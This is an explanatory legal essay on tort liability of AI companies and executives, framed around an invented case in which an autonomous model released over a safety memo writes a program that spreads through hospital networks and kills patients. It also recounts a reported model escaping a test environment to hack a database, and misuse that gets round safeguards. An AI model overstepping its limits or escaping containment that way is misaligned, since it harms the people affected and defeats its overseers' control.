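# Negligence liability of AI company executives who dismiss warnings of catastrophe

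## What negligence is and who can be sued for it

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances. It is part of tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. In the United States, judges in each state have separately made most of that law, case by case. Negligence law covers companies that build AI as well as drivers, surgeons and chemical plants, because a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024).

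Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ people to estimate how dangerous a new model is. Executives can dispute, play down or overrule those estimates. If a catastrophe followed, victims might sue the company for negligence, or the executives personally. A catastrophe here means mass death or injury, or more damage than any single company could pay for. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models. By August 2026, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits, over wrongful death and mental distress among other things. None of this includes a ruling on a catastrophe, so whether victims could recover has to be inferred from older law.

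### An invented case

Suppose a frontier AI developer in California is about to release a model that carries out long computer tasks on its own. After two months of testing, the company's safety team sends the chief executive a memo. It estimates a 2 per cent chance that, within a year of release, the model will act outside its limits and cause a deadly failure of computer systems, most likely in hospitals. The team asks for a four-month delay to build stronger containment, at a cost of about $300 million in lost sales. The chief executive approves the release anyway, replying that the figure is guesswork, that the same team was wrong about the previous model, and that a competitor will launch within weeks.

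Five months later, a customer gives the model an ordinary billing job. While doing the job, the model writes a program that spreads through hospital networks in eleven states. The program locks staff out of records and equipment, and four hundred patients die.

### What the families would have to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. Canadian courts use much the same list, according to the UBC Wiki. The families have the burden of proof, but the standard is lower than the one a prosecutor must meet. Under the New Jersey Courts' *Preponderance of the Evidence (short version)* (1998), a typical statement of the civil standard, jurors must find that an allegation is more likely true than not, and the party with the burden loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

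The families can meet this standard without showing that disaster was likely at the time of release. They have to show that, more likely than not, a reasonable person facing the memo's 2 per cent chance of that disaster would have taken more care.

Whether a defendant owes a duty of care is mostly a question for the judge. Steenson (2011), in *Minnesota Negligence Law and the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, describes the rule in the Restatement, a summary of American tort law that courts may adopt or ignore. Under that rule, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care, and a judge should make an exception only for a whole class of cases and for a stated policy reason. California's rule is similar. Our developer would very probably owe the duty under either rule.

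Minnesota judges have more room to end a case early because duty there depends on whether the injury was foreseeable, meaning a kind of injury a reasonable person would have taken into account beforehand. In 2009 the state's supreme court held that homeowners owed no duty to a visiting child who climbed a bookcase and got hurt, since they could not have foreseen it. Iowa, Nebraska and Arizona have taken foreseeability out of the duty question and left it to juries, while Delaware considered the Restatement's approach and rejected it. A developer sued in Minnesota could therefore ask the judge to rule that the hospital disaster was unforeseeable before any juror had heard of the memo, though the families' lawyers could use the memo to argue otherwise.

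Breach means falling short of the standard of care, the conduct a court expects of a reasonable person in the defendant's position. Under the Restatement, the main considerations are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its possible severity, and the burden of precautions. Under the Hand formula, which combines these factors, a defendant fails to take reasonable care when the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm times its severity. The families' lawyers would weigh a 2 per cent chance of hundreds of deaths against a four-month delay. The defence would answer that the 2 per cent was never a measurement, that no accepted method exists for producing such a figure, and that competitors released similar models without waiting.

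Jurors would ask what a reasonably prudent person would have done, so the chief executive could be sincere and still be found unreasonable. But good reasons would count in her favor. If the team really had raised a string of false alarms, a reasonable person might have discounted this one too. Jurors would also hear about industry practice. Courts treat a company's departure from its industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, van der Merwe and colleagues note, while compliance with regulations usually does not rule it out.

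Causation has two parts. The first, factual causation, requires that the harm would not have happened without the careless conduct. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the state's standard jury instruction, uses the looser phrase "substantial factor". How hard this is to prove depends largely on how the families describe the carelessness. If the careless act was releasing the model, the link to the deaths is plain. If it was skipping four months of containment work, the families must prove that the work would have prevented the outbreak, and the company's engineers will testify that they would have missed the flaw anyway.

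The second part limits liability to the kind of danger that made the conduct careless. Under one instruction proposed by the Restatement's reporters and reproduced by Steenson, jurors decide whether the harm was "of the same general type" as the harm the defendant should have acted to avoid. Here the memo named hospitals. If it had warned only that the model might help someone make a pathogen, the defence would have a serious argument that the network failure was a different risk. A criminal's involvement would complicate the case further. Under the modern trend, a maker is not liable for a third party's misuse of its product if it could not have foreseen that misuse, but some courts have shielded makers, notably gun makers, even when the misuse was foreseeable.

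The last element is damage, and not every loss counts. In 2019, in litigation over a gas leak, the California Supreme Court held that the gas company had a duty to guard against injury to people and property but not against purely economic loss. Under that rule, the families and a hospital with ruined equipment could sue, but a pharmacy across the street whose only loss was a month's sales probably could not.

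Because damage is an element of negligence, nobody can normally sue for damages until someone has been harmed. If the model had run for a year without incident, no patient would have had a claim, even though the chief executive would have made the same decision on the same memo. The team's estimate implied a 49 in 50 chance of that outcome. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that fear of a later judgment makes companies careful enough when the harm is very large, since a court cannot collect more than the company has. They add that years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and that the parties settle the vast majority of viable claims first.

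### From carelessness to intent

Ordinary negligence is the mildest form of fault in this area of law. Gross negligence is more serious. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 425. “Gross Negligence” Explained* (2025) defines it as taking no care at all, or falling extremely far short of what a reasonably careful person would have done. Californians generally cannot sue for gross negligence as a separate wrong, but the distinction matters when a statute or contract depends on it. For instance, a signed waiver can release a defendant from claims of ordinary negligence but not of gross negligence. The customer who ran the billing job may have accepted such a waiver in the terms of service, but the patients signed nothing. Courts have said that failing to guard against a dangerous condition does not typically amount to gross negligence, whereas an extreme departure from an industry standard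 could. By that reasoning, a chief executive who departed from an established industry safeguard would be more likely to be found grossly negligent than one who rejected a new recommendation.

Recklessness, the next step up, is going ahead despite knowing of a serious and unjustified risk. Courts have never agreed on how serious the risk must be or how much the defendant must know about it. Rapp's *The Wreckage of Recklessness* describes two hundred years of inconsistent interpretation. The disagreement would matter a great deal to our chief executive. In California elder-abuse cases the defendant must have known that harm was "highly probable", according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3113. "Recklessness" Explained* (2025), and a 2 per cent chance falls far short of that. The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes, requires conscious disregard of "a substantial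 and unjustifiable risk", according to a court passage quoted in the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021). A jury could well find that a 2 per cent chance of hundreds of deaths is substantial.

Her disbelief also counts for more here than it did under negligence. It is hard to say that she consciously disregarded the risk if she honestly thought the figure was nonsense, but easy if she believed it and disputed it only for the record, so her private messages would matter as much as the memo. An older Restatement definition protects her less, because it also covers someone who had reason to know of facts that would have made the danger plain to a reasonable person.

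Intent is further from negligence. In criminal law, it includes purpose, where a person wants the result, and knowledge, where the person is aware that the result is practically certain. The facts of the hypothetical case are far from meeting either definition.

Three practical things change as fault gets worse:

- **Punitive damages.** This is money above the victims' loss, meant to punish and deter. Under the California Civil Code's *Civil Code section 3294*, plaintiffs must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than the usual civil one. Malice includes "despicable conduct" with a willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. A company pays punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent did the wrong, authorised it or approved it afterwards, or knowingly kept on an unfit employee. If a junior engineer had buried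 the memo, the company would probably owe compensation and nothing more. Here the chief executive read it and decided.
- **Insurance.** Liability policies ordinarily cover negligence and exclude harm that the policyholder intended, so a plaintiff who proves too much can lose the insurer's money. In 2024 the public record did not show whether, or how far, frontier AI developers carried such cover.
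- **Criminal exposure.** An ordinary mistake in judgment is not criminal negligence in California. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 253. Union of Act and Intent* (2025) requires a reckless way of acting that creates a high risk of death or great bodily injury, and the prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

### Four routes into court

After the hospital disaster, four different kinds of case could follow.

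| Who brings the case | Against whom | What they must show | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | The company | Negligence by anyone doing the company's work | To the victims |
| Victims | An executive | That executive's own part in the wrong | To the victims |
| Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Directors and officers | Breach of a duty owed to the company | To the company |
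| The state | The company, its executives, or both | Breach of a statute, or a crime | Mostly to the state, as fines |

The first route is the easiest, because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence on the job even if it did nothing wrong itself. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. If the chief executive had never seen the memo and only one engineer had been at fault, for misconfiguring the containment software, the company would still owe the families compensation.

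The chief executive would not be liable, at least not for the engineer's mistake, even though she could have given him orders or fired him. The U.S. Supreme Court explained why in *Meyer v. Holley* (2003). An interracial couple, the Holleys, alleged that a salesman at a real estate company had kept them from buying a house because of race. They sued the salesman and the company, and then David Meyer, its president and sole shareholder. A federal appeals court held that Meyer's authority to control the salesman was enough to make him liable. The Supreme Court disagreed, because vicarious liability also requires that one person act on another's behalf, with both consenting to the arrangement. A salesman and a company's president ordinarily both act for the company, not for each other.

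The justices accepted that ending housing discrimination was an "overriding societal priority" and still declined to make every supervisor liable without fault. Courts would probably give the same answer to anyone who argued that AI catastrophe is too important for the ordinary rule. Congress can change the rule, and the court listed statutes in which Congress had, including the food and drug law, under which officers in a position of responsibility can be held liable for the company's violations.

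None of this protects an executive from liability for her own acts. In *Morgan v. Eaton's Dude Ranch*, a 1976 Minnesota case, the court held that an officer is liable for an employee's wrong only if the officer took part in it, directed it, or negligently failed to learn of it and prevent it. The ranch manager was not liable because no evidence linked him to the dangerous condition. Our chief executive approved the release herself after receiving the warning, so the families would sue her for her own negligence and would not need vicarious liability. It is less clear whether they would win, and courts differ on how much personal involvement they require.

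In the third route, the injured party is the company, which has lost money through fines, judgments and a falling share price. Its shareholders sue the leaders on its behalf, typically for breaching the duty of oversight, the duty to monitor the company's main risks in good faith. The families get nothing from this suit unless they own shares.

The state can prosecute or seek civil penalties. Under federal law a company can be criminally liable for what its employees do, even if they disobeyed its instructions, as in a 1972 hotel case cited in *Caring About Corporate Due Care* (2020). Individuals are generally liable only for their own crimes. Families must wait until someone has died, but a regulator can fine a company for breaking a safety rule before anyone gets hurt, provided that a legislature or agency has written the rule. Where there is no such rule, officials have to rely on general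 law. Axios reported in August 2026 that more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The laws that might apply were existing ones on consumer protection, privacy and computer crime.

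## The case that existing negligence law already reaches AI companies

Some scholars think the families of the dead hospital patients could sue without any new law. Ramakrishnan defends this view most fully in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), describing negligence as "the only sort of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers". A shorter 2024 essay by van der Merwe and colleagues told developers that they had "considerable liability exposure under existing tort law", but Ramakrishnan co-wrote it, so the two works are not independent. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, who come from computing and philosophy rather than law, add in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that voluntary safety standards "already carry legal force" because courts may use them to decide what reasonable care was.

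### From a general duty to a jury

The argument starts from the general duty of care, which a developer owes to strangers as well as customers, whether or not it has sold anything. This breadth is Ramakrishnan's main reason for preferring negligence to more specialised rules. Negligence covers injuries from a model that the developer uses only internally or that a thief copies. Products liability, the body of law on defective products, would miss many of these injuries because it generally depends on a commercial sale or distribution.

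Van der Merwe and colleagues imagined such a case in 2024, in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked into another company's database. Ramakrishnan calls it the first known case of a misaligned model escaping from a frontier AI company and causing trouble outside.

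Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that the law treats an AI system as property, so nobody can sue it. If a developer argues that its model acted on its own, they want courts to examine the people who shaped the system, for instance by treating its built-in safeguards as evidence of how much care its makers took. In California, a 2025 statute, Assembly Bill 316, already rules out the simplest version of the developer's argument by barring defendants from pleading an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

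How much care is reasonable depends on who is acting and what could go wrong. Courts expect people with special knowledge to use it, and some scholars would hold AI developers to a professional standard, as courts do with doctors. Greater danger also calls for more care. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer needs a stronger justification for releasing a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself than for releasing one that finds flaws in simple code. Benefits count in the developer's favor. The chief executive in the hospital case could tell jurors about the diagnoses and discoveries her model made possible, but the relevant benefit is only what people gained from having the model four months sooner.

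A developer that has tested for a danger can hardly deny having thought of it, and its test results may also show how large it believed the danger to be. If the results show that its leaders knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway, a plaintiff can seek punitive damages. The memo would help the families show that the company foresaw the danger and would also support a claim for punitive damages.

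Other victims may have no memo to use as evidence. Ramakrishnan argues that a model's behaviour can be so bad that it is itself evidence of carelessness, because the developer either skipped a check that would have revealed the tendency or knew about it and released the model anyway. Courts already apply this reasoning, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), to accidents that ordinarily happen only when someone has been careless. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the doctrine to AI models that clearly malfunction. Jurors could then find against the developer without expert testimony, or, in a bolder version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

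This would be a modest new rule. It addresses a shortage of experts who understand frontier models and will testify against the companies that make them. Many of the leading independent testers used to work at those companies, may still own shares in them, and rely on them for access to models.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, objects that negligence law cannot cover harms that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because a court could not name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that the careless act may be the release itself. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. The ruling supports the principle that a release can be negligent, but it helps the families less, because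 a general-purpose model with millions of satisfied users is not too harmful for anyone to use. Still, Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling its model's behaviour unpredictable. The developers all said that they had taken reasonable precautions. If a company told jurors that nobody could have controlled its model, they would be likely to ask why it released the model.

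Weil also argues that the opacity of AI models will make causation hard to prove, since nobody can trace through a model's inner workings whether more containment work would have stopped the outbreak. Ramakrishnan has two answers:

- **Courts can judge the decision without understanding the model.** In lawsuits over car design they examine the manufacturer's policies, its decision to sell and the car's fatality rate. They do not need to explain a neural network any more than they need neuroscience to judge a careless driver.
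- **Courts often relax the proof of causation once carelessness is clear.** In the *Zuchowicz* case, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident then happens, jurors may infer that the act caused it.

Calabresi's rule would fit the hospital case closely, because the memo recommended containment work to prevent this kind of failure. But Ramakrishnan admits that this version of the rule may be unusually generous, and a judge elsewhere could require more from the families.

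### When every company takes the same risk

The chief executive said that a competitor would launch within weeks. Suppose she was right, and every frontier AI developer was releasing similar models after similar tests. Her lawyers would argue that she met her industry's standard.

The classic answer comes from a 1932 case about tugboats, *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains had missed the weather forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. As Kierans and colleagues recount, tugs commonly went without receivers, but the court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo and found a breach anyway. Judge Learned Hand, after whom the Hand formula was later named, reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device,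 and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

Custom is still good evidence because it shows which precautions are practical and which ones people who know the business think are worth paying for. But companies in the same business share a motive to save money at the expense of outsiders, and if custom settled the matter, an industry could lower its legal standard by agreeing to do little. AI gives a further reason for caution about relying on custom. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies keenest to release models may be those that judge their models safest, "however irrationally". The least worried company would then set the pace for the others.

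The difficulty for the families is that radios were cheap and known to work, while containment for a model that runs long tasks by itself may be neither. Their lawyers would do best with a precaution that some competitor had taken. They could cite Anthropic, which withheld a model from public release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. That would show that a leading company can survive a delay, but not that a delay would have made this model safe.

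Applying the Hand formula literally could even favour the chief executive. Suppose a court valued each life at $13 million, close to the figure American transport regulators use. Four hundred deaths would come to $5.2 billion, and 2 per cent of that is $104 million. That is about a third of the $300 million the delay would have cost in sales. The families would reply that the formula should count society's losses, and that much of the $300 million is money customers would have spent later or with someone else. They would add that nobody reading the memo had reason to assume the deaths would stop at four hundred. California's standard jury instruction does not include a formula.

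A strict standard does not guarantee that companies will meet it. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2 per cent chance of causing $200 billion in damage. It can choose one of three safety programmes:

| Cost of programme | Remaining risk | Expected damage to society | Most the developer can expect to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
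| $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The most expensive programme is by far the best for society. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a reason to choose a better programme, because a careful developer escapes liability. This holds only up to a point. With the cheapest programme, the developer's cost and expected loss add up to $60 million, so it would spend $50 million to be free of liability, but not $200 million. If the court demanded the best programme, a developer that cared only about money would buy the cheapest one and risk liability. Executives also care about their reputations and their own shares, so the real incentive is somewhat stronger.

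### Promises, standards and statutes as evidence

Jurors need something to compare the company's conduct with, so the families' lawyers would look for a written standard. Six are available in December 2026. None gives an injured person a right to sue for damages, but lawyers could try to use any of them as evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

| Source | Status | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|
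| Companies' own safety frameworks | Began as voluntary promises; California now requires large developers to publish and follow one | California's civil penalties |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; amended version due to take effect in January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
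| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary means of showing compliance with the EU AI Act | None under the code; under the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None |

A developer's **safety framework** describes the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. American courts usually let jurors hear that a company broke its own safety rule, though they do not treat the rule as the legal standard. This evidence can hurt the company's case because it shows that the company considered the precaution practical and worthwhile. If our developer's framework had promised a containment review before any release, the chief executive would have to explain why she skipped it. Evidence that a company followed its framework carries less weight, because the company wrote the framework.

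The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes a framework for finding, measuring and managing AI risks. Kierans and colleagues argue that it can influence a negligence case without being mandatory, because courts look for reasonable practice and not merely common practice. They also want NIST to add guidance on recording difficult trade-offs and on avoiding "strategic overlooking" of unwelcome findings, a failing that researchers identified in Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima. Because the framework is about how to assess risk, it would be most useful against a company that had no process for doing so. Our developer had such a process, and its staff found the danger and warned the chief executive, who overruled them.

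**SB 53**, a California statute, is the strongest of the six for the families. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and penalises those that do not follow their own. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The listed causes include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The legislature declared that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

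Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat breach of a statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The hospital deaths are that kind of harm. But only the state attorney general can seek the penalties, and a defendant would argue that the statute is about openness and sets no minimum level of safety. A company with a vague framework could comply with it and still be careless. A $1 million penalty is also unlikely to deter an executive weighing $300 million in sales.

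**The RAISE Act.** New York's statute also requires large developers to have written safety protocols and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. A release before January 2027 could not breach the amended version. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, the administration has proposed a framework that would override state AI laws. This threatens both RAISE and SB 53, though the proposal had not become law when AGORA collected the text in July 2026. If Congress enacted such a rule, the families might lose SB 53 as evidence, and whether they kept their ordinary negligence claim would depend on the wording.

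**The EU code.** The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The code, published in July 2025, describes how to meet those duties. The European Commission dropped a separate directive on AI liability in early 2025, so European victims must rely on other liability law. In an American court, the code would at most show that several large developers had accepted certain precautions as workable. Meta publicly refused to sign it, which a defendant would cite to argue that the industry had no common practice.

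**The White House Accord.** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed this agreement on 29 September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and "robust internal controls". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies accepted in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

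The Accord has no penalties, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) points out, but it would help a plaintiff because its commitments are specific and most have firm dates. Jurors could easily tell whether a company had kept them. A company that had no auditor in February 2027 would be departing from a standard it had accepted.

Complying with the Accord would be weak evidence of care. The Accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish, according to Stan, so a company could hire one on 31 December, release a dangerous model a week later and still have complied. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reasonably asks who will audit the auditors, though Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them. The Accord's value as evidence could change quickly, because the White House is considering whether to make it binding,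 according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Ramakrishnan thinks that promises to governments can be more than evidence, and that courts should not let developers deny that they owe the public the care they promised. Developers gave the Biden White House voluntary safety commitments in 2023. Ramakrishnan argues that governments sought such promises partly to protect potential victims, and plausibly held back from regulating partly because they had them. Ramakrishnan concedes that this stretches the usual rule, under which the person suing must have relied on the promise. The argument would apply at least as well to the 2026 Accord, since the government is sticking to self-regulation after obtaining it.

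Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to guard against models whose behaviour would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, even when the victim loses only money. The families do not need this extra duty, because the law already protects them against physical injury, but it would matter to the pharmacy that lost a month's sales. Locking hospital staff out of their computers is a plausible example of such behaviour, although the pharmacy would still have to persuade a court that the duty extended to bystanders.

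### Would companies promise less?

If plaintiffs can use a company's promises against it, its lawyers will advise it to promise little. Some courts have taken this worry seriously. Virginia's, for example, have long refused to let plaintiffs use a company's private rules to set the standard of care, partly to avoid punishing companies for aiming higher than the law requires. The worry is justified as far as wording goes, because SB 53 leaves much of a framework's content to the developer, and a lawyer can easily change "we will not release" to "we will consider whether to release".

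A company would not protect itself by publishing no safety commitments, however. The owner of the tugboat *T.J. Hooper* was held liable for failing to equip it with a working radio, though it had never promised to do so. If one developer deleted its commitment to containment reviews, the families could show the jurors a competitor's commitment. California also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York is due to follow.

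A record of precautions also helps defendants. When a teenager's family sued OpenAI over his suicide, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly before release, and cited its published safety scorecard. Kierans and colleagues draw on research with judges, attorneys and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that good documentation of safety governance can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. The finding may not fully apply to AI, because nuclear operators face inspectors who would notice missing documents.

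Less testing would be worse than vaguer promises. Ramakrishnan concedes that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers, because each result may become evidence that they knew of one. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can require them to test or report. AI developers in the United States face far less regulatory pressure. If the chief executive in our example had never asked for a risk estimate, there would have been no memo. The families could argue that failing to test was careless, but they would have to prove what the tests would have found.

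Both works suggest ways for legislatures to reverse the incentive. Van der Merwe and colleagues propose requiring companies to investigate and document risks, and counting that work as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against developers that cause harm without having hired competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, such a company's directors and officers would be personally liable for the victims' losses. The same could apply if the company had left out a safety measure that a comparable developer was using and that would probably have prevented the disaster. Executives would then have a strong personal reason to commission reports that might contradict them.

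Ramakrishnan doubts that even these changes would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, and that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he had concluded that these capabilities were emerging, and that independent inspectors need legal power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

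## The case that negligence claims would mostly fail

The best guides to how a frontier AI developer would defend itself are companies' arguments in chatbot lawsuits and the work of sceptical scholars. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Victims, such as the families in the hospital case, would then have to prove carelessness, which is harder while companies are still working out what reasonable safety practice is.

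### Disagreement as a matter of judgment

The chief executive's lawyers would first argue that nobody has a long record of forecasting AI disasters and that experts disagree widely. She read the memo, thought its figure was wrong and made a decision, which is her job. The lawyers could compare her to a doctor who follows one of two respected schools of thought, and who is not negligent merely because the other turns out to be right.

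Hindsight makes this argument stronger. Fathom's *Do AI Developers Have a Duty to Keep* gives the example of a juror with no expertise deciding whether a company chose reasonable tests ten years earlier, in "a very messy and very nascent field". By then, the field will have changed so much that companies may learn nothing useful about reasonable care from the verdict.

The families answer that doctors earn this latitude by examining the patient. The chief executive called the figure guesswork, but a guess can be too low as well as too high. Jurors would want to know whether she asked how the team had reached 2 per cent, or had anyone else check it. Doubting the team would also lower her estimate of the risk, but not to zero. If she gave the team only one chance in four of being right, and thought there was no danger otherwise, her own estimate would still be a 0.5 per cent chance of a deadly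 failure in hospitals.

An executive would have a much better defence if she had commissioned an independent review, received a risk estimate of one in 100,000 and relied on it, because she could have taken reasonable care even if the estimate was badly wrong. Courts often defer to executives' business judgment when shareholders sue, but they do not normally do so when strangers injured by the company sue.

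### Users who get round the safeguards

If a criminal, rather than an ordinary billing customer, got the model to write the hospital program by splitting the attack into innocent-looking coding tasks, the developer would say that the criminal caused the deaths.

OpenAI has already made such arguments in response to a complaint from the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself. Besides citing its safety tests, it blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said ChatGPT had pointed him towards help more than 100 times.

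OpenAI makes a similar case about Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where a ChatGPT user killed eight people in February 2026. The company had banned the shooter's account, but she opened another (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI says in its motion to dismiss that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026, *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*). It also denies having the special duty to warn that psychotherapists have when a patient threatens a particular person.

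Judges do end some cases at this point. Courts have ruled that car dealers need not check whether customers have valid licences, even though some customers will predictably drive badly. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns to hack into a crypto wallet, and thinks it implausible that the developer should be liable simply because the model's lessons made the theft possible.

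A third party's crime breaks the chain of causation when the defendant had no particular reason to guard against it, but not when the defendant's carelessness was its failure to guard against that crime. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), an intruder attacked a tenant in the hallway of a Washington apartment building. The landlord knew of earlier crimes in the building's common areas and had let security decline. A federal appeals court held the landlord liable because it should have protected tenants from such attacks.

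Frontier AI developers are closer to that landlord than to a car dealer. As Ramakrishnan points out, severe misuse is among the main risks they have publicly promised to reduce, so they could hardly call it unforeseeable. The argument would then turn to the quality of the safeguards. A company has a good defence if its controls held out for months against a skilled attacker, and a weaker one if a user could get around a ban by opening a second account. The families of people that user killed could argue that each of the 1,800 refusals was a chance to notice something was wrong.

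American law seldom requires anyone to protect a stranger from a third party, so a claim that a company should have called the police faces a serious objection. A claim that the company released a dangerous model mostly avoids this objection, because the company's own act created the danger.

A criminal's involvement can still reduce what the developer owes. In California, a defendant that is partly to blame can owe all of a victim's economic losses, such as lost earnings, but only its own percentage of noneconomic losses, such as grief and loss of companionship. If jurors put 80 per cent of the blame on the attacker and the rest on the developer, the developer would owe a fifth of the noneconomic losses, and the attacker would probably never pay the remainder.

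AI agents may add more people to the list. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a problem of "many hands", in which an agent acts on instructions from its developer, its user and sometimes other agents, so nobody is clearly responsible for the result. This problem is harder for criminal law, which needs a guilty individual, than for negligence law, where jurors can find several defendants careless and divide the blame.

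### Speech, services and products

A company can also argue that its chatbot's answers are speech, which the First Amendment may protect, or that the chatbot is a service and not a product, in which case the law on defective products does not apply.

Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play fictional characters, used both arguments after a 14-year-old user killed himself and his mother sued. Its free-speech argument had a long history. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role-Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors* describes "a mountain" of rulings that dismissed negligence and product claims against media companies, including claims over suicides and killings. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), for example, two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopaedia. A federal appeals court held that the book's ideas were not a product and that the publisher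 had no duty to check them.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case against Character.AI proceed. She wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" were speech (quoted in Brittain 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*). According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it.

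The *Garcia* ruling is an early decision by one trial judge. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her First Amendment analysis cursory. She said only that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, so another judge could easily rule the other way.

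A negligence claim does not depend on whether the thing that caused the harm counts as a product. In 2023 a California judge handling lawsuits over social media addiction held that the platforms were not products but still let the negligence claims go ahead. The First Amendment also does not protect every use of words that gets someone killed. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to find him killed another driver by forcing his car off the road. California's supreme court upheld a verdict against the station and rejected its free-speech defence.

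The speech argument would be strongest if a model had only explained something, such as how a pathogen spreads, and a criminal had used the explanation. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI makes this argument in the Florida State University shooting suits, saying it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. The argument would do little for our developer because its model ran a program that locked nurses out of patients' records, which caused harm whether or not any doctor or nurse read the program.

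Companies might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. That defense is harder to make for a chatbot because its messages come from the company's own servers, as Semafor explains. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework."

### Warnings that were too general

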